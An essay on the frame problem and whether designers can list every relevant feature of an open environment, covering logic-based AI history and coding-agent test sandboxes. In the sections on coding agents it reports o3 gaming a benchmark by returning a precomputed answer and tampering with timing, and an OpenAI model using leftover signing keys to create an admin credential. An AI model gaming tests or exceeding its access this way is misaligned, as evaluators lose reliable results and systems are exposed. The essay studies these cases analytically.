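# The Frame Problem and Whether Designers Can List Every Relevant Feature of an Open Environment

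## Models, features and open environments

The frame problem is the difficulty of working out what an action changes without checking everything it leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as a technical problem for artificial intelligence programs that reason in formal logic. Philosophers later extended the name to the broader question of how any reasoner decides which facts are relevant to what it is doing. That question is also a practical one for people who build or test machines that act, because they have to work from some description of the machine's surroundings. Every description leaves things out, and some of the omissions turn out to matter. This raises the question of whether a designer could ever list in advance every feature of an environment that makes a difference.

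### A coding agent in a container

Suppose a company wants to know whether a coding agent (a language model that can read files and run commands) can fix a bug in a program that checks customers' ages. The testers put the agent in a container, a walled-off software environment on a larger machine. They supply the program's files, a set of tests that should pass once the bug is fixed, and a list of permitted commands. Real set-ups are similar. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding models, used a disposable container in which the agent ran without special privileges or network access.

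The testers in the example have thought about the files, the tests and the commands, but not about the clock, credentials left behind by an earlier run, or other users of the same machine. The example is made up, but all three have caused trouble in practice. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a study of unreliable software tests in industry, describes an age check in which the program read the time a moment after the test did, so the test could fail even though the program was correct. It also describes tests that ran side by side and overwrote one another's shared settings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model under test found signing-key material left over from earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

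A *feature* is any property of an environment that can take different values, such as the position of a cup, the permissions on a file or the time on the clock. A feature is *relevant* if its value affects how good the outcome of some available action is. Formally, let x be an assignment of values to all the features, and let U(a, x) measure how good the outcome is when the agent does a in x. Feature i is relevant if U(a, x) ≠ U(a, x′) for some available action a and some pair of assignments x and x′ that differ only in feature i.

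Relevance in this sense depends on what the agent can do and on what people want from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a robot taking a teacup out of a cupboard. If the robot's job is to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot, but the newly bare shelf matters more if the job is to clean the cupboard. The definition is also broad, because a single odd combination of circumstances is enough to make a feature relevant. Plenty of relevant features will therefore hardly ever cause a problem.

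An *unmodeled feature* is a feature of the actual environment that a given model does not represent. Most, such as the colour of the server's casing, are harmless. *NovelGym* (2024) describes a test environment for agents that meet unfamiliar situations, and similarly allows that something new in the world may be irrelevant to a particular agent, which then does not need to adapt.

In a *closed environment*, a finite specification fixes the objects, the actions and their effects in advance. Chess is the standard example. In an *open environment*, objects, actions or effects can appear that were not in any prior specification. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction for games, using "open" to mean that the rules, the entities or the effects of a move may change during play.

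A *sandbox* is a restricted environment for training or testing an agent, and the container is one. A sandbox can still be open, because limiting what the agent can reach does not guarantee that the designers' description of the inside is complete or will stay true.

The best recent evidence on this comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of 89 tasks that coding agents carry out in containers. People and language models had reviewed the tasks before release, and testers had tried to exploit them. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later audited the collection and found defects in 28 tasks. In 12 of those, something outside the task had changed since release, such as the version of a software package, a public programming interface or the content of a web page. The containers were fairly careful sandboxes, but they still depended on outside conditions that no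 specification kept constant.

### Whose model, and what kind of omission

The *designer's model* is what the people who build or test a system represent about its environment. The *agent's model* is what the system itself represents. When engineers wrote every fact into a robot by hand, the robot could hardly represent anything they had missed, but a system that learns can. According to *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an engineered model contains what the engineers know and consider important, while a learned model reflects connections in the training data. A language model trained on a great deal of writing about computers may well represent clocks, access keys and shared machines, even if the people testing it never considered them.

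The research organisation METR encountered this problem in 2025, although it had tested its tasks on people and agents, partly to make them hard to cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task that asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code instead found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timing, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. The designers presumably knew that the answer was somewhere in memory, but their model of the environment didn't include the fact that the agent's code could access it.

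The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) describe how self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move. Many drivers know that edging forward startles the birds, but the cars lacked this knowledge until engineers added it.

Some research programmes define surprise from the agent's point of view. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that the US defence research agency DARPA counts a situation as novel when it violates assumptions in the agent's model of the world. By that standard, a leftover credential could completely surprise the testers without being novel to the agent.

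Designers leave things out for different reasons. Somebody who omits friction from a simulator usually knows that friction exists. The omission saves computing time, and the designer can put friction back, or vary it, to see how much the results depend on it. There can be good statistical reasons for such omissions as well. Dietterich (2017), in slides for a conference talk, gives the rule of thumb that a learned model's error rate goes up with the complexity of the model and down with the size of the sample. With little data, then, a designer should oversimplify on purpose. (Only up to a point, of course, since a model that leaves out too much will be wrong for that reason.)

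Designers can run the friction test only on features they have thought of. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked up the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only once the product was on sale in Asia. A designer who had thought of people sleeping on the floor could in principle have varied that in a simulator as easily as friction. Decision theorists use the term "unawareness" for not having thought of a possibility, which differs from having it in mind and being unsure of it.

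A designer may also consider a feature but misjudge it. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) allows for this by describing models as dropping details that are irrelevant "or believed to be irrelevant". In Terminal-Bench, for example, the people who contributed tasks had considered time and set limits, yet more than half of the failed runs in the repaired version ended because time ran out. With the model GPT-5.4, the scores of two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) differed by about 20 percentage points. Buchanan and colleagues closed most of that gap by allowing up to 32 times as long, so the difference was largely in speed rather than ability.

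*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) defines "unknown unknowns" as the aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture. By that definition, friction that an engineer deliberately left out of a model is an unknown unknown for the machine, even though the engineer knows about it.

### Obstacles and routes

An unmodeled feature is an *unlisted obstacle* if it spoils a plan and an *unlisted route* if it opens a way to the goal that the designer did not foresee.

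Obstacles are the more familiar kind of unlisted feature. One Terminal-Bench task was to speed up a database query, but its checker also required the agent to leave the database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instructions did not mention. Limited computing resources can also be an obstacle. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and least resources.

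The best-documented route is the history that programmers keep of every change to a project. Many coding tests ask the agent to repair an old bug from a public project, and the container may still hold later history that includes the real repair. The builders of one such test collection had deleted this later history from Python projects. For other languages, they cut the link to the online copy but left the local history intact. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing the remaining later history. No model scored higher afterwards, and the largest drop was 8 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller drops could be noise, but it is hard to explain by chance alone why none of the eight models improved.

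Calling this cheating would often be unfair. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that found the original fix in the version history and copied it almost line for line, and notes that a developer given the same task would have done exactly the same. Some unforeseen routes are good solutions. In five Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate rose from 15% or less to over 50% after repairs that mainly changed the checkers, because agents had often been producing valid answers that the old checkers rejected.

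Unlisted obstacles are easier to notice than unlisted routes. A failed run gives somebody a reason to look for the cause, but a success by an unlisted route looks like any other success until a person reads the record. Closing the known routes can also leave others open, so lists of precautions grow. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) separated the agent from the task's code, limited its connections to an approved service and switched off web search, but the agent could still search through a different function. The safeguards in *sudo L7* (2026), another test of coding agents, cover leftover processes, altered system packages, forged grades and even a starting version of the code dated after the container started.

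*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) uses the example of a robot that pushes a box across a rug. The robot may reach its goal exactly as planned and still leave the rug dirty. This side effect arises because the robot's model contains the details its task requires and nothing about rugs.

### Measuring the gap

The *model gap* consists of the relevant features missing from the designer's model. One can measure it by counting those features or by calculating the expected utility lost because they are missing. Let d be the choice that looks best on the designer's model, and d* the choice the designer would make if the model included the missing features. The expected loss is E[U(d*)] − E[U(d)], with both expectations taken over the actual environment, including the missing features. If adding those features would not change the designer's choice, the loss is zero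 however many are missing.

The count and the loss can move in opposite directions. Suppose the testers of the age-checking program have missed the clock and one leftover credential, and could deal with either without any effort if they knew of it. The clock spoils one run in a hundred and wastes an hour each time. The credential leads to an intrusion once in a thousand runs, and each cleanup takes 500 hours.

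| Situation | Missing relevant features | Expected loss per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and credential both missing | 2 | 10 + 500 = 510 hours |
| Credential found and deleted; four new packages arrive, each with an unlisted setting as troublesome as the clock | 5 | 5 × 10 = 50 hours |
| Clock fixed instead; the credential now opens ten times as many systems, with ten times the clean-up | 1 | 5,000 hours |

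In the second row, the gap more than doubles when measured by count but shrinks by about nine-tenths when measured by loss. In the third row, the count halves and the loss increases nearly tenfold.

Real losses can be just as lopsided. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) examined automatically generated tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. For two of the programs it studied, the machine's language and region setting accounted for all 1,081 such tests, because it changed the wording of error messages. In Terminal-Bench, the five tasks with the over-strict checkers accounted for about 63% of the total change in success rates across the 28 repaired tasks.

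Both measures are less exact than the table suggests. The count depends on how finely one divides features, since "the clock" could be one feature or several (the hour, the time zone, the drift between two machines). Losses also cannot always be added together. In a container, a leftover credential or an open network connection may be harmless alone, but the two together are dangerous.

### Three questions about the list

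Whether designers can list everything combines three questions that need separate answers: whether they can list all the features of an environment, whether they can list all the relevant ones, and whether they can cover enough of the relevant ones to put a limit on the harm that the rest might do.

A yes to the first question implies a yes to the second, because a list of everything includes whatever is relevant. A yes to the second would close the model gap, though designers could still misjudge a feature on their list, as with the time limits. A no to the first does not imply a no to the others. Perhaps nobody can write down every property of a kitchen, but a cook's list might still cover everything that matters for making tea, or anything it misses might at worst spoil a cup. Saisubramanian and colleagues hold that a perfect description of an open environment is generally infeasible and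 that designers cannot in practice foresee every harmful side effect. These are pessimistic answers to the first two questions, but they leave the third open.

Early artificial intelligence research seldom faced these problems. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) describes how researchers tested most of their programs in microworlds, limited domains with few objects and few possible actions. A typical microworld held four blocks that the program could stack and unstack. It had twelve possible facts of the form "X is on Y" and four of the form "X is clear", meaning with nothing on top of it, for a total of sixteen yes-or-no features. This list was complete because the designers gave the world no other features, such as weight or moving air. Methods that worked there did not scale up to more realistic domains. Even within the microworld, a program could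 not prove from the rules for stacking and unstacking that lifting one block leaves a different block clear.

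## The frame, ramification and qualification problems

The rules for stacking and unstacking blocks list what each action changes. Researchers call such rules effect axioms (an axiom is a statement the program takes as given). Effect axioms imply nothing about what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) when they tried to prove that one person could telephone another.

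### Looking up a telephone number

McCarthy and Hayes described a plan to look up a phone number and then dial it. They used the situation calculus, a logical language in which a *situation* is the state of the whole world at one moment and an action leads from one situation to the next. A *fluent* is a feature the designer has put into the model that can change between situations.

At the start, the caller has a telephone and a telephone book, and the other person is at home and listed in the book. Looking up a listed person gives the caller the right number. Dialling it starts a conversation if the caller has a telephone and the other person is at home. Anyone would accept the plan of looking up the number and then dialling it, but the premises do not entail that it will succeed. The conditions for dialling must hold after the lookup, and the premises guarantee them only before it. They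 do not rule out that consulting the book makes the telephone disappear or sends the other person out of the house.

McCarthy and Hayes made the proof work by extending the axiom about lookups, so that the caller keeps every possession and the other person does not move. They called the additions "quite ad hoc". Researchers now use the term *frame axioms* for statements about what an action does not change.

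With n actions and m fluents (facts that can change), a designer might need as many as mn frame axioms, or 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 fluents. If each action changes five fluents, the designer needs 500 effect axioms to describe the changes and 99,500 frame axioms to state what each action leaves unchanged. More compact notation can reduce the number of frame axioms. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, credits Robert Kowalski with showing that one axiom can cover all the fluents a given action leaves unchanged, which would reduce the total to about 100.

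Many frame axioms are also false. Schubert points out that nothing in real life guarantees that the other person, or all of one's possessions, will stay put while one reads a telephone book. Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, make the same point about an axiom that anyone awake will still be awake after eating breakfast.

The name "frame" comes from a remedy that McCarthy and Hayes sketched in their paper. The designer attaches fluents to a frame and describes each action by listing only the fluents it changes. The program treats the rest as unchanged. Ordinary programs already work like this, since giving one variable a new value leaves the others as they were. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, had two lists for each action, one of facts to add to its description of the world and one of facts to delete. It left everything else untouched,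 which Schubert calls the "sleeping dog" strategy. This is fast, but it works only if both lists are complete.

### Inertia and the gun that unloads itself

These methods rely on *inertia*, the assumption that a fact stays as it is unless something changes it. This is usually safe because the everyday world is fairly stable and most actions, such as moving a cup, affect very little of it.

Ordinary logic has trouble with assumptions that are only usually safe, because new information can never cancel a conclusion. McCarthy's *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* explains that a proof from a set of premises remains a proof when someone adds more. But a person who assumes that the telephone is still on the desk must be able to change their mind after hearing of a burglary. Logicians call a system that allows this *nonmonotonic*.

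Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, explains the frame default that Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980. Alice is in a room and Bob is not, and then Bob enters. The program uses an effect axiom to conclude that Bob is now in the room. For Alice, it uses a default rule: if she was in the room before, and nothing contradicts the assumption that she is still there, the program concludes that she is. A matching rule lets it conclude that Carol is still outside if she was outside before. The program can't use that rule to conclude that Bob is still outside, because the effect axiom contradicts it.

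McCarthy tried a different approach, in which facts persist unless something abnormal happens. The program considers only the accounts of events with as little abnormality as the axioms allow. In 1986 Hanks and McDermott found a simple story that this method gets wrong, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person who is initially alive. According to the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, shooting somebody with a loaded gun kills them, and normal facts persist.

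In the expected account, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies. The only abnormality is that the person stops being alive. In another account, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. This account also has one abnormality, the unloading, so neither account is more economical than the other. The program can conclude only what is true in both, so it cannot conclude that the person dies.

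Hanks and McDermott thought their example showed a weakness in nonmonotonic logics generally. Lifschitz replies that they never tested Reiter's frame default, because their version of the story in default logic still relied on minimizing abnormality. By 2001 the frame default was part of a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed.

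### From "if" to "if and only if"

Nothing in the Yale story would unload the gun. *Explanation closure*, which Schubert developed from a proposal by Andrew Haas, uses this kind of observation. For each type of change, the designer lists every action that could cause it. If none of those actions took place, the program concludes that the change did not happen.

In Schubert's example, a robot holding an object walks from one place to another. The closure axiom is that if the robot stops holding something, it has either put it down or dropped it. Suppose the robot is no longer holding the object after the walk. Then the walk must have been an act of putting down or dropping. It was neither, so the robot must still be holding the object. (The robot in this world can do only one thing at a time. Otherwise it might have dropped the object on the way.)

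A designer needs at most two closure axioms for each fact, one for its becoming true and one for its becoming false. For 1,000 facts, that makes at most 2,000 closure axioms, instead of up to 100,000 frame axioms.

Reiter combined the effects and the explanations into a single *successor state axiom* for each fact. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, gives the general form. Let F be a fact, let a be an action that is possible in situation s, and let do(a, s) be the situation that results. Write γ⁺(a, s) for the condition that a makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) for the condition that a makes F false. Then:

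F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

In words, a fact holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. (The designer also has to make sure that no action does both at once.)

This solves the telephone example. Suppose that the only way to get a telephone is to buy one and the only way to lose it is to give it away:

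HasPhone(do(a, s)) ↔ a = buy ∨ [HasPhone(s) ∧ a ≠ give away]

The caller has a telephone in the first situation and then looks up a number. Looking up a number is not buying a telephone, so the first alternative is false. The second is true because the caller already had a telephone and looking up a number is not giving it away. The caller therefore still has the telephone. A similar axiom shows that the other person is still at home. Lookups appear in neither axiom, and both apply equally well to eating breakfast or painting a door.

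The words "only if" make this possible. The original effect axioms were just that if somebody buys a telephone, they have one, and if they give it away, they don't. The new axiom adds that this fact can't change in any other way. McIlraith calls this a completeness assumption, meaning that the axioms cover every condition under which an action can make the fact true or false, directly or indirectly.

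A designer can't derive this assumption from the effect axioms. Schubert's example of an effect axiom is that a fragile object breaks if the robot drops it. The matching closure axiom is that if an object breaks, the robot dropped it. This is a further claim about the robot's world, and it would be false in a real kitchen, where cups also break when something hits them.

Explanation closure does have an advantage over default inertia because it can leave a question open. Suppose a robot is next to neither of two adjacent windows and then goes up to the first. Whether it is now also next to the second depends on exactly where it stops. A program using default inertia would conclude that it is not. Schubert's closure axiom allows for the possibility that going up to one object brings the robot next to others nearby, so a program using it draws no conclusion. Schubert shows why guessing could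 be dangerous with an example in which there is a sniper across the street and only the first window has its blinds drawn. A robot that wrongly assumed it was not next to the second window could be exposed to the sniper.

But the method can account only for causes that somebody has listed. The subtitle of Schubert's paper limits the method to "worlds with fully specified actions", and the paper gives several examples of what goes wrong elsewhere. Under one closure axiom, an object changes location only if the robot walks and the object is either the robot itself or something it is carrying. A robot that used this axiom in the real world could pick up a box and then prove that nothing anywhere had moved horizontally while it did so.

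Similarly, a planner might use the axiom that the money in a pocket runs out only if its owner spends it, but somebody could steal the money or it could fall out. Adding theft and loss to the list of causes makes the axiom more accurate, but then the planner can't prove that there will be enough money for the bus, since waiting at a bus stop doesn't rule out a theft. With a longer list, the program is wrong less often but can reach far fewer definite conclusions.

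Schubert considered restricting the location axiom to fairly large objects in the robot's surroundings, but saw no principled way to choose such restrictions. An agent may be able to affect an object even from far away.

McIlraith considers the completeness assumption reasonable for industrial equipment with a fixed number of components in a controlled environment. These conditions are close to the definition of a closed environment. The assumption is less clearly reasonable for a coding agent's container. For example, an axiom that a settings file changes only when the agent edits it would fail if parallel tests overwrote the file.

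### The spoon in the cup

If somebody moves a cup with a spoon in it, the spoon moves too. A description of the action "move the cup" is unlikely to mention spoons, let alone everything else a cup might hold. The *ramification problem* is how to work out such indirect effects without listing them separately for every action. The assumption of inertia makes this harder, because on its own it implies that the spoon stays where it was.

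Schubert deals with this by adding general rules about carrying. An object carries whatever is in it, on it or held by it, and anything those things carry. Whatever an object carries is in the same place as the object. In one example, a robot picks up a blue box containing a cup and walks to a new location. The axioms imply that the cup is now at the new location, that the box is still blue and that a doormat elsewhere has not moved. The proof has to rule out the possibility that the robot lifted the cup out of the box while picking the box up. If a video camera was also at the starting point, the axioms leave open whether it moved. Schubert thinks this is correct, because the camera might be attached to the robot.

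Rules like these can also lead to the wrong conclusion. McIlraith gives an example from a power plant, in which a pump supplies water to a boiler through a pipe called a header. One rule is that if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters the header. Suppose everything is working and somebody turns the pump on. Water should then enter the header, but the rule would also hold if no water entered and either the power supply or the pump had broken down. Each of these three outcomes includes one change besides the pump being on, so a program's search for the fewest changes does not single out the right one.

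McIlraith's solution is to treat the rule as working in one direction only, so that it can explain why water enters but never why a pump breaks. A fact can then change only through effect axioms or rules that have that fact as their outcome. A procedure combines all of these into successor state axioms. Water enters the header after an action if and only if at least one of the following is true:

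- somebody is filling the header by hand;
- the power supply and the pump are working and the pump is on;
- water was already entering, and the action was not stopping the siphon.

(The last condition is there because once water starts to flow, a siphon keeps it flowing even if the pump is off.)

McIlraith's procedure works only if the chains of cause and effect contain no loops, which is why the title includes "Sometimes". McIlraith expects the absence of loops to be common in industrial equipment without feedback. Lifschitz is more doubtful about explanation closure in general, writing that it is not straightforward to extend to indirect effects. This is why the Space Shuttle program used Reiter's frame default. The program's effect axiom for flipping a switch covered only the switch's position, and the other effects followed from rules describing the control system.

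*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) proves that its method for updating a database of objects and relations handles ramifications correctly, in a precisely defined sense. If a conclusion holds after an action but not before, it must depend on some fact that the action added. If an action's effects contradict the general rules, the method detects the contradiction and does not silently repair it.

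Contradictions of this sort could help designers, because they signal that something is wrong with the model. But an indirect effect that nobody has thought of need not cause one. If no rule connects cups with their contents, the cup can move and the spoon can stay behind in the model without contradiction.

### Crossing the river

The *qualification problem* is that the success of even a simple action depends on more conditions than anyone can list. In the standard example, which Thielscher (1996) discusses at length in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, a car won't start if there is a potato in its tail pipe. Drivers don't check for this, and even if they did, somebody could put a potato in while they were walking round to the driver's door.

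McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a 1980 essay, approaches the problem through a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals need to cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two people. The solver must find a way to get everyone across without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank, because the cannibals would then eat the missionaries.

Saul Amarel represented each state of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle compactly, using three digits for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. If one missionary and one cannibal row across, the state becomes 220, and if the missionary rows back, it becomes 321. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations of digits, so a program can easily search them. One solution takes eleven crossings: 331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020,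 031, 010, 021, 000.

McCarthy asks what justifies the step from the words of the puzzle to those three digits. He imagines giving the puzzle to somebody who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If you exclude bridges, this person suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse, or having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. McCarthy calls this person "an inventive dunce". If you give up and reveal the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars. After you deal with those objections, the dunce suggests that there might be a sea monster.

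The puzzle mentions neither the bridge, which would be another route, nor the leak, which would be an obstacle. Amarel's representation cannot express either, and ordinary logic gives no reason to leave them out.

One could add to the puzzle that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. McCarthy considers this cheating, because people understand the puzzle without these additions. He also suspects that the only way to do this without leaving loopholes would be to describe the three-digit representation in English.

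His own proposal is *circumscription*, which means assuming that the only things with a certain property are the ones that must have it, given the stated facts. Nothing in the puzzle requires there to be a bridge, so there isn't one. The obvious problem is that nothing in the puzzle requires there to be any oars, either. McCarthy gets round this by rewording what everybody knows about boats: a boat will get people across a river unless it has something wrong with it or some other obstacle gets in the way. In symbols, this is roughly:

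Boat(b) ∧ ¬∃z Prevents(z, b) → CanCross(b)

The program applies circumscription to the things that might prevent the crossing. The facts don't require any to exist, so it assumes there are none. It can then conclude that the boat will work without considering the oars.

The drawback of McCarthy's approach is that it has to treat "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing that can exist, like a boat or a missionary. McCarthy expects some philosophers and scientists to be reluctant to accept this, and he challenges them to find another way to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat."

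This device lets a designer represent obstacles that nobody has thought of, and later formal work on missing possibilities uses similar placeholders. But it provides no information about those obstacles. The program assumes that nothing is wrong with the boat unless the facts show otherwise.

How far to trust this assumption depends on the circumstances. By convention, people who set puzzles mention everything relevant that common sense doesn't already imply. But if six real people came to a riverbank and asked for help, McCarthy would treat the result of circumscription only as a hypothesis. He writes that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture". The conjecture that the stated facts include all the relevant ones is another completeness assumption, but the program can withdraw it. A cautious program could look for further facts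 before acting on it.

Thielscher shows that circumscription needs to take account of causes, for much the same reason as in the Yale shooting problem. Suppose somebody tries to put a potato in a car's tail pipe and then start the engine. We would expect the potato to go in and the engine not to start. But a program that assumes as few obstacles as possible could also conclude that the potato was too heavy to lift and the engine started, because each outcome involves only one obstacle.

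To avoid this, Thielscher treats the presence of an obstacle as another fluent. The program assumes that no obstacles exist at the start, and that one appears later only if something causes it. Putting the potato in the pipe blocks the pipe, which explains why the engine won't start. Nothing in the story would make the potato too heavy, so the program rejects that explanation.

Sometimes a car's engine won't start even though the driver has ruled out every cause they can think of. Thielscher calls such failures "miraculous" and attributes them to the reasoner's partial knowledge of the world. They can begin or end without any apparent change in the situation. Thielscher's program classifies a failure as miraculous only if no obstacle in its model could explain it.

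For a designer, a failure of this kind is good evidence of an unmodeled feature.

### Axioms that are nearly always true

McCarthy gives two reasons why it won't help for the program to treat a bridge or a sea monster as improbable. The first is that it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given a situation as artificial as the one in the puzzle. He gives more weight to the second, which is that people arrive at the normal interpretation before they have thought of bridges and sea monsters. Assigning probabilities requires a sample space, or set of possibilities, and at this stage nobody has one that includes sea monsters.

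Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, uses probability differently. Juba accepts that successor state axioms are not strictly true outside toy domains, and suggests treating each one as true with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. This ε covers every way in which the axiom might fail. Designers do not have to list exceptions such as sea monsters, because they can estimate ε by observing how often the axiom is false.

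Programs can still use ordinary logic with such axioms. If a conclusion follows from k axioms with error probabilities ε₁, …, εₖ, the probability that it is false is at most ε₁ + … + εₖ, because it can be false only if at least one of the axioms is. For example, if a plan depends on 20 axioms and each fails at most once in 1,000 cases, the plan will fail at most 2% of the time. If it depends on 1,000 such axioms, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. Juba shows that no better general limit is possible without knowing more about how the errors are distributed.

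This partly answers McCarthy, because it lets a designer estimate how often unlisted obstacles will cause trouble without knowing what they are. But the estimate applies only if future cases resemble those in the sample. For example, a boat's record on a quiet river may be a poor guide to its performance on a fast one.

The estimate also covers only how often an axiom fails, not how much damage the failure does. In the earlier container example, the leftover credential caused trouble much less often than the clock but did far more damage.

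This method also may not reveal unlisted routes. If nobody uses the bridge, the axiom that people cross the river only by boat will be true in every observed case.

### Language models in fully specified worlds

The methods described so far require somebody to write axioms. Language models can work from a description in ordinary English, and researchers have tested whether they can keep track of what actions do and don't change. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on three sets of problems called TRAC, ActionReasoningBench and ACPBench. The problems come from simple artificial domains, such as one where trucks move crates between depots.

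Wu and Liu compared their own method, ProRAC, with several other ways of prompting the models. ProRAC first has the model extract the initial state, the list of actions and the question. The model then works through the actions one at a time, checking whether each is possible and writing out the new state of every object. Finally, it answers the question from the last state. The prompts also describe each action's preconditions and effects in English.

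With ProRAC, all three models scored 100% on the TRAC problems, which involve stacking blocks and have at most five actions. Without it, GPT-4o had scored between 89% and 97% when asked directly. The results on ActionReasoningBench, where there can be as many as 19 actions, varied much more:

| Domain and task | Model | Asked directly | With ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery, effects of actions | GPT-4o | 45.5% | 91.3% |
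| Mystery, effects of actions | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2% | 100% |
| Depots, tracking the state | GPT-4o | 73.7% | 94.7% |
| Visitall, tracking the state | GPT-4o | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| Grippers, effects of actions | GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% | 59.6% |

ProRAC usually helped the two larger models, but it often made GPT-4o-mini worse. Wu and Liu suggest that Visitall was difficult because its descriptions list every connection between locations, which makes them very long. They also found and corrected many wrong answers in the official key to ActionReasoningBench, but they could not check every problem, so small differences in the scores may not mean much.

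Without any help, GPT-4o correctly answered at least 90% of the yes-or-no questions about the results of actions in every ACPBench domain. The models had more difficulty judging whether a whole sequence of actions was possible and whether it achieved a goal. In one domain, DeepSeek-V3 scored 100% on these questions when asked directly, but only 60% with ProRAC.

Wu and Liu noticed that many of the mistakes corresponded to the three classical problems. They relate the frame problem to cases where a model sometimes changed the state of an object unrelated to the action or failed to update a related one. Models also missed indirect effects, which is the ramification problem. After moving a block from the top of another block to the table, a model might fail to notice that the block underneath was now clear. For the qualification problem, they describe models that overlooked that an action's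 preconditions were satisfied or added preconditions of their own, which GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to do.

The comparison is fair for the frame and ramification problems, but the qualification problem is different. McCarthy's difficulty was that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action in the real world. In these tests, the prompt listed them all, and the models did not stick to the list. A model that invents an extra precondition is behaving like the inventive dunce, who worries about leaks in a puzzle that has none, though the same habit might be useful in a real boat.

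Researchers are still using these benchmarks with newer models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on 1,040 open-ended questions from ACPBench Hard, divided equally among eight tasks. These included working out which actions are possible, what an action changes and what the next action should be. The study found evidence of two distinct planning abilities, so a single overall score could be misleading.

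Wu and Liu argue that if language models can't reliably solve basic problems in well-defined settings, they are even less likely to succeed in uncertain, open-ended ones. This may be true of long plans, in which one mistake about the state of the world can invalidate every later step. But keeping track of listed features and identifying unlisted ones are different skills. A program that uses successor state axioms always keeps track of the blocks, yet it can't include a bridge in a plan unless somebody has put bridges into its model. A language model may make mistakes about the blocks, but its training data includes text about bridges, leaky boats and missing oars.

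## Deciding what is relevant

A person can know that boats leak and still row out without checking for a leak. Philosophers took up the frame problem because it is hard to think of the right facts at the right moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their interest to 1978, when Daniel Dennett wondered how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true as it acts. Jerry Fodor raised much the same question in 1983 when he asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate after an action.

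A robot could have a compact and correct set of successor state axioms and still take far too long to work out which of their consequences matter to its task, so neither question is about how to write axioms.

### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett explains the wider problem with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but it had not realized that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

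R1's model of the room included the fact that the bomb was on the wagon, but R1 failed to infer that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. A planner misses the same kind of indirect effect when it moves a cup and does not update the position of the spoon inside.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. R1D1 makes no mistakes in its reasoning, but any action has endless implications, and R1D1 has no reason to consider the one about the bomb before the one about the walls.

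The last robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and adding each one to a list of things to ignore. The bomb goes off again. R2D1's labels may all be correct, but it has to examine every implication to label it, so it saves no time. To get the battery out safely, a robot has to examine the implication about the bomb while leaving nearly all the others unexamined.

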